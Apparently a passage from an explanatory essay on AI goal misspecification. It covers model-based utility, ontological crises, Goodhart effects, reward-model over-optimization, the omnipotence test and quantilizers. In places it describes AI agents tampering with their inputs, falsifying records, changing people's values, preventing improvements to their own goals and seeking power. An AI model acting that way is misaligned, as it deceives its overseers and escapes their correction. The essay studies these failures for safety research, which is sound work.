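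On every layout he checked, some way of completing the task earned more than 0.75, so an agent that gave up the task was not getting the most reward available. The best plans he found pressed the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. But agents with the reset action learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which looks more like a failure to learn than a clever strategy. When each press reduced the reward by 0.1, agents learned the task in every run. So even when a goal's highest score requires real work, an agent trained on it can still end up changing its inputs instead.

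### Defining the goal over a model of the world

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a more basic repair in 2012. People care about many things they are not currently observing. Hibbard, for example, cares whether his dogs are happy, and when they are out of sight he relies on his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives an artificial agent a goal of this kind, which Hibbard calls a model-based utility function. It has four steps.

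1. **Learn a model.** From its record of past actions and observations, hₘ, the agent picks the program that best explains the record, with a penalty for length:

$$q_m = \arg\max_q \; P(h_m \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

Here q is a candidate program, |q| is its length in bits, and P(hₘ | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in the record, given the actions.

2. **Infer the hidden states.** The program has internal variables that stand for things in the world. For any longer record h, the agent works out how probable each history z of those variables is.

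3. **Score the states.** The designers' goal gives a utility to each history of the variables, and the agent averages these utilities by probability:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_m)\, u_{q_m}(h, z)$$

4. **Act.** The agent chooses the actions that lead to the highest expected total of u over time.

Suppose an agent's goal is a warm room. The agent scores 1 if the room is warm and 0 if it is cold, and is now 10 per cent sure that it is warm. Holding a match to the thermometer would produce a high reading, but the agent's model includes the match, which fully explains the reading. The probability that the room is warm therefore stays at 10 per cent, and so does the expected score. Turning on the heater might raise both to 95 per cent, so the agent turns on the heater.

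Hibbard's own example also shows why the agent keeps its sensors working. A switch in the world keeps its position for four steps, and then a coin toss resets it. The agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the switch's next position. It can see the switch but can also overwrite what it sees. If it leaves its view alone, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its view, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. A prediction-seeking agent that scored points for predicting its inputs instead of the switch would overwrite them and average 1.

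Hibbard points out that in a world without chance, an agent with a perfect model could stop observing without losing anything. It would still gain nothing from the delusion box. The same reasoning applies to an agent that could edit its own beliefs, as long as it judges each plan with its current model, which predicts that believing the room is warm will not heat it.

### What a model-based goal leaves open

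Hibbard's proposal makes a substantial improvement by removing the reward for self-deception, but the agent still has no direct access to the world, so the goal depends on the model it learns. The designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned that model, and the description has to pick out the right variable in it later. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. If nothing in the learned model matches "John Smith" or "healthy", or if several things do, the goal is undefined.

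The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. He notes that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a good answer for gross mistakes, which tend to show up early. It is less reassuring if the model predicts every observation well but its "health" variable tracks the medical records instead of health. An agent with that model could raise its score by falsifying the records, and its designers might not notice that its goal refers to data.

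By 2015 Hibbard had added two corrections of his own. A learned model is only an approximation, so the agent should keep improving it. But each improvement also changes the utility function, so an agent that maximizes its current function may try to prevent improvements. He suggests splitting the work between a first agent that learns the model without acting and a second that acts on it. The designers can let the first agent learn for as long as they like, which improves the starting function, but the second agent still has to update it as people and circumstances change.

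Hibbard's other correction concerns goals that depend on people's reactions. In 2001 he had suggested that AI should learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language and use it as a reward. He later saw that a system could increase this reward by altering people to express more happiness. A model-based goal does not prevent this, because the people really have changed and the model correctly records the change.

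Hibbard had the agent score future events by the values people held at an earlier time, before it could influence them. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) explains that an agent that always uses the same date will serve outdated values. If its design moves the date forward, the agent has a reason to remove that part of its design. If it learns from people's values as they change, it has a reason to change them. He proposes using up-to-date values but giving a score of zero to any action that raises the score by changing what people value. He finds it hard to imagine a proof that this would work and hopes instead to estimate the probability of failure.

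### When the picture of the world changes

Another weakness of a goal about the states of a model is that the agent may replace the model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, where atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined, and its new model may not include them. It has to translate its goal into the terms of the new model before it can plan anything.

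Goals defined over observations avoid this problem. A camera delivers the same kind of image whatever physics the agent believes, so a reward-seeking agent never has to reinterpret its goal. These goals survive a change of model most easily, but they are also the most vulnerable to the delusion box. Defining the goal over the world instead exposes it to an ontological crisis. De Blanc accepts that risk because builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

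He tries out a method of translation on a very small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places in a row. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The method looks for a translation φ that gives, for each state s of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ of the old one. The new score is the average of the old scores:

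$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

De Blanc looks for a φ that lets each model be used in place of the other. Translating a place in the five-place model into the four-place model, taking one step to the right there, and translating the result back should give an answer as close as possible to the five-place model's own prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should agree on what the agent would see. A program started from random translations and adjusted them to reduce the mismatch. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the first two columns below. The last column applies it to a different goal, standing at the old third place.

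| Place in new model | Old place it corresponds to | Score if the goal was the right end | Score if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method translates the original goal perfectly, partly because the agent can see the right end in both models. For the other goal, the method sends the agent to the fourth place, which is correct if "third" meant "one step from the right end" but not if it meant "two steps from the left end". Both descriptions fit the same place in the old corridor, so the designers had no reason to choose between them.

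De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a small, finite number of states, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same. A deeper problem is that there is no fact about whether the middle place is really the old second place or the old third, although the half-and-half entry looks like uncertainty about one. Averaging the scores uses arithmetic to settle a question about what the designers wanted.

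### Which concepts survive translation?

Recent work offers some hope that important concepts often carry over. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about their observations but explain them with different hidden variables. It gives conditions under which one agent's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Roughly, the variable must account for everything that separate parts of the data have in common, and any one of those parts must be enough to work it out. For example, a thermometer in either half of a container of gas at equilibrium can measure the gas's temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one half are almost no help in predicting the other. De Blanc's agent might therefore have kept its goal if the designers had defined temperature by these two properties instead of by the movement of atoms.

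The guarantee holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately, which makes it more useful in practice. But it assumes that the agents agree in their predictions, and a system usually changes its model because the new one predicts better. The four-place and five-place corridors, for instance, differ in how many steps it takes to get from one end to the other. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that a one-line dictionary entry is often enough to explain a word between cultures with similar experience, but explaining "horse" to people who have never seen one takes a long description.

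"Person" may be harder to translate than "temperature". The formula for total happiness assumes that minds can be counted. This is easy while each mind has one body and one continuous life, but harder if a system comes to model minds as processes that can be copied, paused and merged. If two computers run the same program in step, the sum might include one mind or two, and counting two would double the pair's contribution to the total. A translation that gives each answer a probability of one half would count the pair as one and a half minds, which nobody intended. Better predictions would not settle the count, because both answers fit the same observations. The designers never had to decide such cases when they wrote the goal, so a system that meets one needs a decision from people as well as a better translation.

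## How wrong can a goal be before maximizing it does harm?

Even a goal that refers to the right things will differ somewhat from the true value, because nobody can write the true value down exactly. The usual warning about such differences is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth imagines a university department that counts publications as a proxy for good research. This helps at first, but later its members publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

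Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true value plus a constant. This proxy scores every outcome wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so maximizing it does no harm. Another proxy could be right about every outcome except one and still be disastrous, if that one outcome is a catastrophe and the proxy scores it highest. The harm depends on which outcomes the proxy gets wrong as well as on how large the errors are.

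### Unforeseen maxima

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes how a designer can miss such an error. The designer thinks of some policies, Π_N, and works out that one of them, π₁, scores highest on the goal U. The designer also expects π₁ to do well by the true value V, and concludes that it would be good to build a system that maximizes U. But the system searches a larger set of policies, Π_M, which also contains a policy π₀ that the designer never considered:

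$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

The outcome of π₀ is an unforeseen maximum. For instance, if the goal is to produce smiles, the designer may think of making people happy, but a powerful system could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter it can reach into microscopic smiling faces. The standard example from a real proposal is Schmidhuber's compression goal, which he expected to lead to art and science.

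Arbital suggests that people overlook such policies because, when they look for ways to reach a goal, they look for ones they would also like. If so, a designer who can't think of a harmful way to maximize a goal has only weak evidence that there isn't one. Good behaviour during development is also weak evidence if the system has few options then and gains more later.

Forbidding a bad maximum tends to promote a similar option, because the ban removes one policy without changing what the goal rewards. In Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, a designer wants a machine to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water, but the score rises with the amount of water, so the machine floods the building. When the designer forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms, it stays under the limit while building other machines that flood the building. Finally, the designer changes the score to 1 for a full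 cauldron and 0 otherwise. Four buckets would fill the cauldron with a probability of 99.9 per cent, but a crowd of machines that keep refilling it would raise the probability to 99.99 per cent, so the extreme plan still scores higher.

Patching can work when the options are few enough to list. It is much less promising when the system can find options its designers can't, because they learn about each one only after the system has found it.

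The smiling faces also show why the top-scoring option often looks extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. Here the goal does not constrain size, so making each smile as small as possible produces the most smiles.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns Russell's observation into a theorem. It describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of, only some of which are included in the machine's goal. Because resources are limited, increasing some attributes eventually requires reducing others.

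Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, and the true value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can total at most 100. Wellbeing and diversity are hard to measure, so the goal includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose, using invented figures, that revenue and engagement start at 2, the other two attributes start at 6, and no attribute can fall below zero. The true value is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it may pass through a state where all four attributes are at 5 and the true value is 20, the highest possible. But the goal's score there is only 10, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 and the other two reach zero. The goal's score and the true value are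 then both about 14.1, which leaves the true value lower than at the start.

According to the theorem, if the system settles at the maximum of its goal, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the goal includes. That would raise the score, so the system would not yet have reached the maximum.

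Driving an attribute to its minimum is not always disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions that together allow an arbitrarily large loss. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than any chosen level, which they express as the compactness of a certain set. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

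Neth argues that the compactness condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. The true value is x + y. Neither attribute can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. If the goal counts only happiness, the system ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

| Starting point | True value at the start | True value after maximizing happiness | Best possible |
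|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 6.64 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 6.64 |

The example is compact, but maximizing the goal does harm only from the first starting point. In the second case, beauty has a minimum, which limits the loss. The condition is also too strong. It rules out any true value function with a limit to how bad things can get, but Neth points out that goals can fail in the same way when there is such a limit.

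He replaces compactness with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When the condition holds, maximizing the goal eventually makes things worse than they are now. Actual Balance is easier to check than compactness and seems to describe many real omissions. For example, a goal that omitted human freedom would meet the condition if no amount of wealth or safety could make up for having no freedom.

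Neth's condition covers only the long run, and the model gives little indication of how soon the harm arrives. He also notes that a goal can be wrong in ways other than leaving something out. It could include every attribute but weight them wrongly, or it could score something that merely correlates with what people want.

### One wrong score

Cross and colleagues model goals that leave nothing out. In the model, researchers train an agent until its goal g meets a proxy condition, which is a test of how similar g is to the true value f. They then let the agent optimize the world. An optimizer takes a goal, a starting distribution over states of the world and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k rises, the expected score on g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states with scores close to the highest possible. A goal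 is catastrophic if the expected true value tends to the lowest possible level as k grows, for every optimizer and starting distribution.

One such optimizer is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies the starting probability p(x) of each state by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales:

$$P_k(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\, e^{k g(y)}}$$

In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction where two trains are arriving. The true value is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 if only the second turns, 0.4 if only the first turns, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The agent's goal scores the first three states correctly but gives the crash 1.0. Suppose all four states are equally likely at the start and the agent is a Boltzmann optimizer.

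| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected score on the goal | Expected true value | Expected true value if the goal were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

With only four states, the error does some harm from the start, but in a larger world the harm can be hard to see at first. Suppose there are 1,000 states. One is a crash that the goal scores at 1.0, and the other 999 are divided equally between true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, all scored correctly. The expected true value rises steadily from 0.67 at k = 0 to 0.87 at k = 10, so anyone testing the agent in that range would see only improvement. But the value falls to 0.62 by k = 50 and to 0.01 by k = 100.

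Cross and colleagues ask how strict the test has to be to exclude every catastrophic goal. Suppose there are finitely many states, all scores lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the fraction of states where g and f differ. Their first theorem covers a true value function that varies but never reaches 1, so no state is perfect. A catastrophic goal can then pass if the test allows even one wrong state. For a junction with 20 two-way switches, the researchers would therefore have to verify all of the roughly one million states.

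The second theorem covers worlds with some perfect states and at least three levels of true value. In these worlds, a catastrophic goal must underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one. If 100 states out of 1,000 are perfect, a goal needs at least 101 errors to be catastrophic. This protection depends on the ceiling at 1, which stops a goal from scoring any state above a perfect one. If the agent's scores could go higher, one error would again be enough. A goal can also do a lot of damage without being fully catastrophic.

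The researchers might instead accept small errors everywhere and large ones only rarely, for example by requiring g to be within 0.01 of f on 99.99 per cent of states. Cross and colleagues prove that in a bounded world of continuously varying states, a catastrophic goal can pass any test of this kind, however strict. They construct one by copying the true value function almost exactly and adding a spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. The spike can always be made narrow enough to fit within the exceptions the test allows.

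Their last result concerns the wrong weights that Neth mentions. The agent's goal rises with every attribute that people care about but may trade them off differently than people do. This guarantees that the agent heads for the frontier, where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. But it could end up anywhere on the frontier, because Cross and colleagues can construct a goal of this kind that has its maximum at any state there. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent's goal includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

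Less extreme mistakes in the weights can do fairly little harm, depending on the shape of the frontier. Suppose the true value is 2a + b and the goal is a + 2b. If resources limit the two attributes by a² + b² ≤ 1, maximizing the goal achieves 80 per cent of the highest possible true value. If the limit is a + b ≤ 1 and neither can be negative, the agent puts all its resources into b and achieves 50 per cent. Both losses are much smaller than the loss in the railway example, even though the goal reverses the weights.

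### How much would a designer have to specify?

Marklund and colleagues measure the similarity between the goal r̂ and the true reward r\* by the information that one carries about the other. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that takes random actions is useless but fairly harmless, since it will probably fall over and lie there. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximizes a random goal could rearrange the world into something nobody wants. A designer who starts with no knowledge of the true reward therefore needs to supply enough information to get from the second situation back to something acceptable. The bound is:

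$$I(r^*; \hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

- **I(r\*; r̂)** is the number of bits of information that the goal contains about the true reward.
- **V†** is the safety threshold. An expected true reward below it counts as catastrophic.
- **V̄ + σ̄/2** is the baseline. V̄ is the best expected true reward that a capable agent could get by maximizing a goal written in complete ignorance of the true reward, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case.
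- **d_KL** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins, one with a chance of heads equal to the threshold and the other with a chance equal to the baseline. It grows as the baseline falls further below the threshold.
- **p_att** is attainability. For each outcome, take the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. Then take the largest of these.

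Suppose that the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a billion. The divergence is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 2.82 - 0.49 = 2.33 \text{ bits,}$$

and dividing by attainability gives about 2.3 billion bits.

A simplified case shows why attainability matters so much. Suppose all outcomes are sorted into a billion groups, and only one group will turn out to be possible. The designer has to fix the goal without knowing which one, so the goal has to rank a safe outcome first in a large share of the groups. This takes an average of 2.33 bits per group.

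2.3 billion bits is about 290 megabytes, far less than the text that developers use to train a language model, and some of that text contains information about what people value. But collecting that many bits by asking people which of two answers they prefer would take at least 2.3 billion choices, because each choice supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be much larger. They suggest that picking out one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of entries.

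These estimates rely on the strong assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives the agent no information about any other. But two futures that differ only in the wording of one log file are almost certainly about equally good. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version that groups outcomes into cells, where outcomes in the same cell share one true reward and the rewards of different cells are independent. The formula stays the same, except that p_att is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the cell.

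They argue that the number may hardly change. If similar outcomes are always possible or impossible together, then reaching a cell is as hard as reaching any one outcome in it. But this is a further assumption, and the bound depends heavily on it. Suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about one in a thousand, and the bound falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. With a billion outcomes in each cell, it falls to about 4. A broad description such as "the lights stay on" covers a huge number of detailed futures, and a capable agent can usually reach one of them. The bound is valuable because it identifies what the danger depends on, but it doesn't establish that the required amount of information is out of reach.

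### Over-optimization in trained systems

Developers can see a mild form of this problem in language models, which they often train with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then supplies the score to maximize. In an influential 2022 study, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, so that they could calculate the true reward as well as the proxy being maximized. As the trained model's behaviour moved away from where it had started, the gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the distance, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across several training methods and model sizes.

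This also happens when the score comes from a written checklist. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and scientific questions, using a weaker AI judge to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a much stronger judge marked answers to questions from a separate benchmark. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46 per cent.

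The stronger judge is also a language model and can be wrong. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a fixed bias in either judge would only shift its curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Part of the decline seems to come from using the same checklist at every step. When they removed a random half of the criteria at each step, the score on scientific questions fell by 16 points instead of 22.

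Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the amount of human feedback limits the benefit. In their model, a system chooses a response using M comparisons between pairs of responses, and K measures how far its choices may move from the starting behaviour. The most it can gain in true reward is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

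Here σ is the spread of true reward among responses, and p is the fraction of possible responses that suit a given prompt. The predicted pattern closely fitted the results of tests with a large gold reward model, smaller learned reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons.

Extra feedback raises the ceiling on the gain only slightly, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With p = 1, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2σ, and a hundred times as many allow at most 6.0σ, an increase of only 16 per cent. The safe distance K also grows slowly with feedback, so a developer who optimizes much harder needs vastly more data to stay within it.

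The answers in these experiments became worse, but nothing like a catastrophe followed, and developers who were watching could have stopped at the peak. The experiments confirm that the rise and fall in the larger railway example also happens in real training, but not every imperfect proxy produces it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis of methods that select among a model's outputs, in which some proxies lead to steady improvement, some to immediate decline, and some to a decline followed by a recovery.

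### Would training produce a harmful goal?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved only that a harmful goal could pass a test, not that training would produce one. They describe the spike at the worst state as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The bound from Marklund and colleagues is stronger in this respect. If its assumptions hold, any process that supplies too little information will give catastrophic results on average, whichever goal it produces. The bound's weak point is its assumption that the rewards are independent.

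The probability of harm can depend on the number of options. Suppose training gives the agent at the four-state railway junction a goal with exactly one wrong score. Each state is equally likely to have the wrong score, which is a random number between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest score only if its score is the wrong one (a 1 in 4 chance) and exceeds 0.9 (a 1 in 10 chance), so the probability is 2.5 per cent. Maximizing such a goal achieves an average true value of 0.825, much better than the 0.50 from setting the switches at random.

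Now suppose there are a million states, the best of which has a true value of 0.9, and 44 of them have random scores. The goal scores more than 99.99 per cent of states correctly. But there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one of the 44 scores above 0.9, and if one does, a strong enough optimizer will choose a wrongly scored state. Because the errors fall at random, the chosen state's expected true value is about the average for all states, and it is usually not the worst state.

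Two things then determine how bad the result is. The first is the quality of a random option. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, a response the feedback doesn't cover is on average as good as the system's starting behaviour, so a misled system gains nothing but does little harm. In the model of Marklund and colleagues, a random outcome is far worse than the present. This assumption is more realistic for a system that can rearrange the physical world, since most arrangements of matter do not support human life. The assumption of Aouad and colleagues suits a chatbot whose possible answers are mostly harmless.

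The other is whether a trained system's errors resemble random ones. Neural networks seem to favour simple functions, which makes an isolated spike unlikely. Cross and colleagues consider using this tendency to estimate the probability of catastrophe but find that the answer depends on which functions the training process treats as simple. Errors that follow a pattern can also be worse than random ones. In the checklist experiments, many prompts shared criteria such as "well-organized", so a model that learned to open every answer with a neat summary could earn undeserved credit on all of those prompts.

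*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies goals that mistakenly give a small reward for something useful only as a means. Suppose that achieving the real aim earns 1,000 points but is possible only once every 100 steps, an average of 10 points a step. If the goal also gives 50 points for each step spent holding the means, an error only a twentieth the size of the reward for the aim, the highest-scoring policy is to hold the means forever and never achieve the aim. People could easily introduce such an error when they approve of a system's progress towards an aim, because they may reward the progress itself.

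In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a goal has to be exactly right. He considers the argument that two goals can agree over familiar options but differ when a system searches a much larger space, so an option's top score on one goal is no guide to its score on the other. He says the argument isn't airtight, and that its defenders need to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples, such as the mind without boredom, are specific kinds of change, so they don't show that every small change is ruinous.

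Carlsmith then applies the argument to people. Human values differ too, and some of his friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky thinks would be nearly worthless. If every small difference in values destroyed all value under strong optimization, most people would be as dangerous to one another as a paperclip maximizer if they gained complete control of the future. Carlsmith thinks that many people would create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. If he is right, some differences in values don't destroy all value even under very strong optimization. This is untested, though, and people who disagree about ethics still share a body plan, a kind of brain and much of their upbringing. A trained system may share far less of this with us.

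## Should a goal be judged at unlimited power or at limited power?

In the railway world with 1,000 states, the flawed goal improves matters at a power of 10 and almost always causes a crash at a power of 100. So whether the goal is acceptable depends on the power at which we judge it. Yudkowsky takes the strictest view. In Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, he imagines that a system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome directly. If the result would be bad, he thinks its designers should treat that as a bug, however far the system is from such power.

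### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky judges a goal at unlimited power because failure there exposes a more general flaw, not because he expects anyone to build an omnipotent machine. If NASA's engineers found that their code would blow up a rocket's engines when four planets lined up, they would fix it even if the next such alignment were a century away, because the code must be handling some general case wrongly. Similarly, a system that is harmless only because it searches for harmful options and keeps finding none is already using its computing power badly.

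The test applies to the whole system, so a system with an imperfect goal can pass if it stops in time. Programmers could watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button, but only if the gains are slow enough for people to react. Yudkowsky would have the system detect new abilities itself and pause until the programmers approve their use. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones, because the system would then ignore strange new options until people extend the list. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are only his second line of defence.

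In the discussion under the entry, a commenter whom another participant calls Paul considers whether a system with many interacting parts must stay safe even if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He would like that property but finds it ambitious. He also doubts that it matters much, because he doesn't expect huge gaps in power to open up unnoticed, and he thinks designers can say fairly precisely how large a gap is safe. One point in his favour is that training changes a neural network in many small steps, so each version is usually only slightly stronger than the last.

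The reply is that if a system becomes unsafe when part A gets too far ahead of part B, its designers should make it detect the gap and then limit A or suspend itself. This is convincing when the check is easy to write, and designers who can say how large a gap is safe have already done much of the work of writing it. But it doesn't refute Paul because, as another participant points out, he had called the scenario unlikely and hadn't claimed it was safe.

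Judging a goal over a limited range of power is reasonable only if something other than the designers' forecast keeps the system inside that range. Engineers rate a bridge for a certain weight, and it isn't defective just because it would collapse under an infinite load. But a bridge has no tendency to increase its own load, whereas a system that maximizes almost any goal has a reason to gain power and so to leave the range its designers rated it for.

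Scott Garrabrant takes a milder position in *Robustness to Scale*. He wants a design's safety not to depend on the system being too weak to do harm, but he accepts that developers might knowingly build one that does. He also wants designs to keep working when the system falls short of the ideal, which the omnipotence test doesn't check. For example, doing whatever people would choose if they knew all the facts may be an excellent goal for an omniscient system, but a system that understands people badly could do a lot of harm pursuing it.

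### Quantilizers

If nobody can write a goal that is safe to maximize without limit, designers could pair an imperfect goal with an agent that favours high-scoring actions but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this soft maximization. The best-known version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of the remaining actions at random according to their base probabilities.

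The table applies this to the two railway worlds, where the goal wrongly gives the crash the top score. All states are equally likely in the base distribution.

| Fraction kept, q | Expected true value, 4 states | Expected true value, 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

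With four states, the crash makes up a quarter of the base distribution, so quantilizing helps only slightly before it starts to do harm. With 1,000 states, the crash is rare, and a quantilizer that keeps a quarter of the states gets close to the best possible result of 0.9.

Taylor proved a general bound. Let c be a cost that the goal fails to count, and suppose it is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

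The bound holds because discarding the other actions makes each remaining one at most 1/q times as likely as before. If human signal operators cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that imitates them causes a crash at most once in 10,000 decisions, no matter how wrong its goal is. No other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score on the goal.

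The choice of q matters a great deal. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the base distribution, and the true value is the score minus a hidden harm that averages 0.005 under that distribution.

| q | Average score on the goal | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
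| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

The guarantee is best at q = 0.1, but a developer who can measure only the score will see it improve all the way down the table.

The guarantee also assumes that the goal leaves out only costs. If some rare human actions bring huge benefits that the goal doesn't count, a quantilizer may discard them, and only imitating people would then preserve their average result. But if the hidden costs are known to be small, full maximization may be better than quantilizing.

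The bound limits breakthroughs as well as disasters. If a human researcher's plan has a one-in-a-billion chance of curing a certain cancer, a quantilizer that chooses among such plans with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-million chance. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks that people already do fairly well, where a moderately better result is worth having.

Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. With q = 0.1, a single choice can make an action ten times as likely, but ten separate choices can make a whole sequence of actions ten billion times as likely. Choosing a complete plan at the start limits the increase to a factor of ten again, but the number of possible plans grows too fast to rank them all.

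An older proposal was to build a satisficer, an agent that accepts any option above a set score. The usual objection is that it might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get an acceptable score. MIRI notes that a quantilizer can avoid this if handing a task to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. That was easier to assume in 2015 than it is today, when people routinely delegate work to AI agents. If one human plan in a thousand involves building a powerful maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could build one every time without violating the bound.

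### Penalties for leaving a base policy

Developers of language models often use a related method. They subtract a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from a base policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. In the version that Marklund and colleagues study, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] \;-\; d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

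Here r̂ is the proxy, P₀ is the base distribution, and λ is the optimization pressure. The solution is again the Boltzmann optimizer, applied to policies instead of states.

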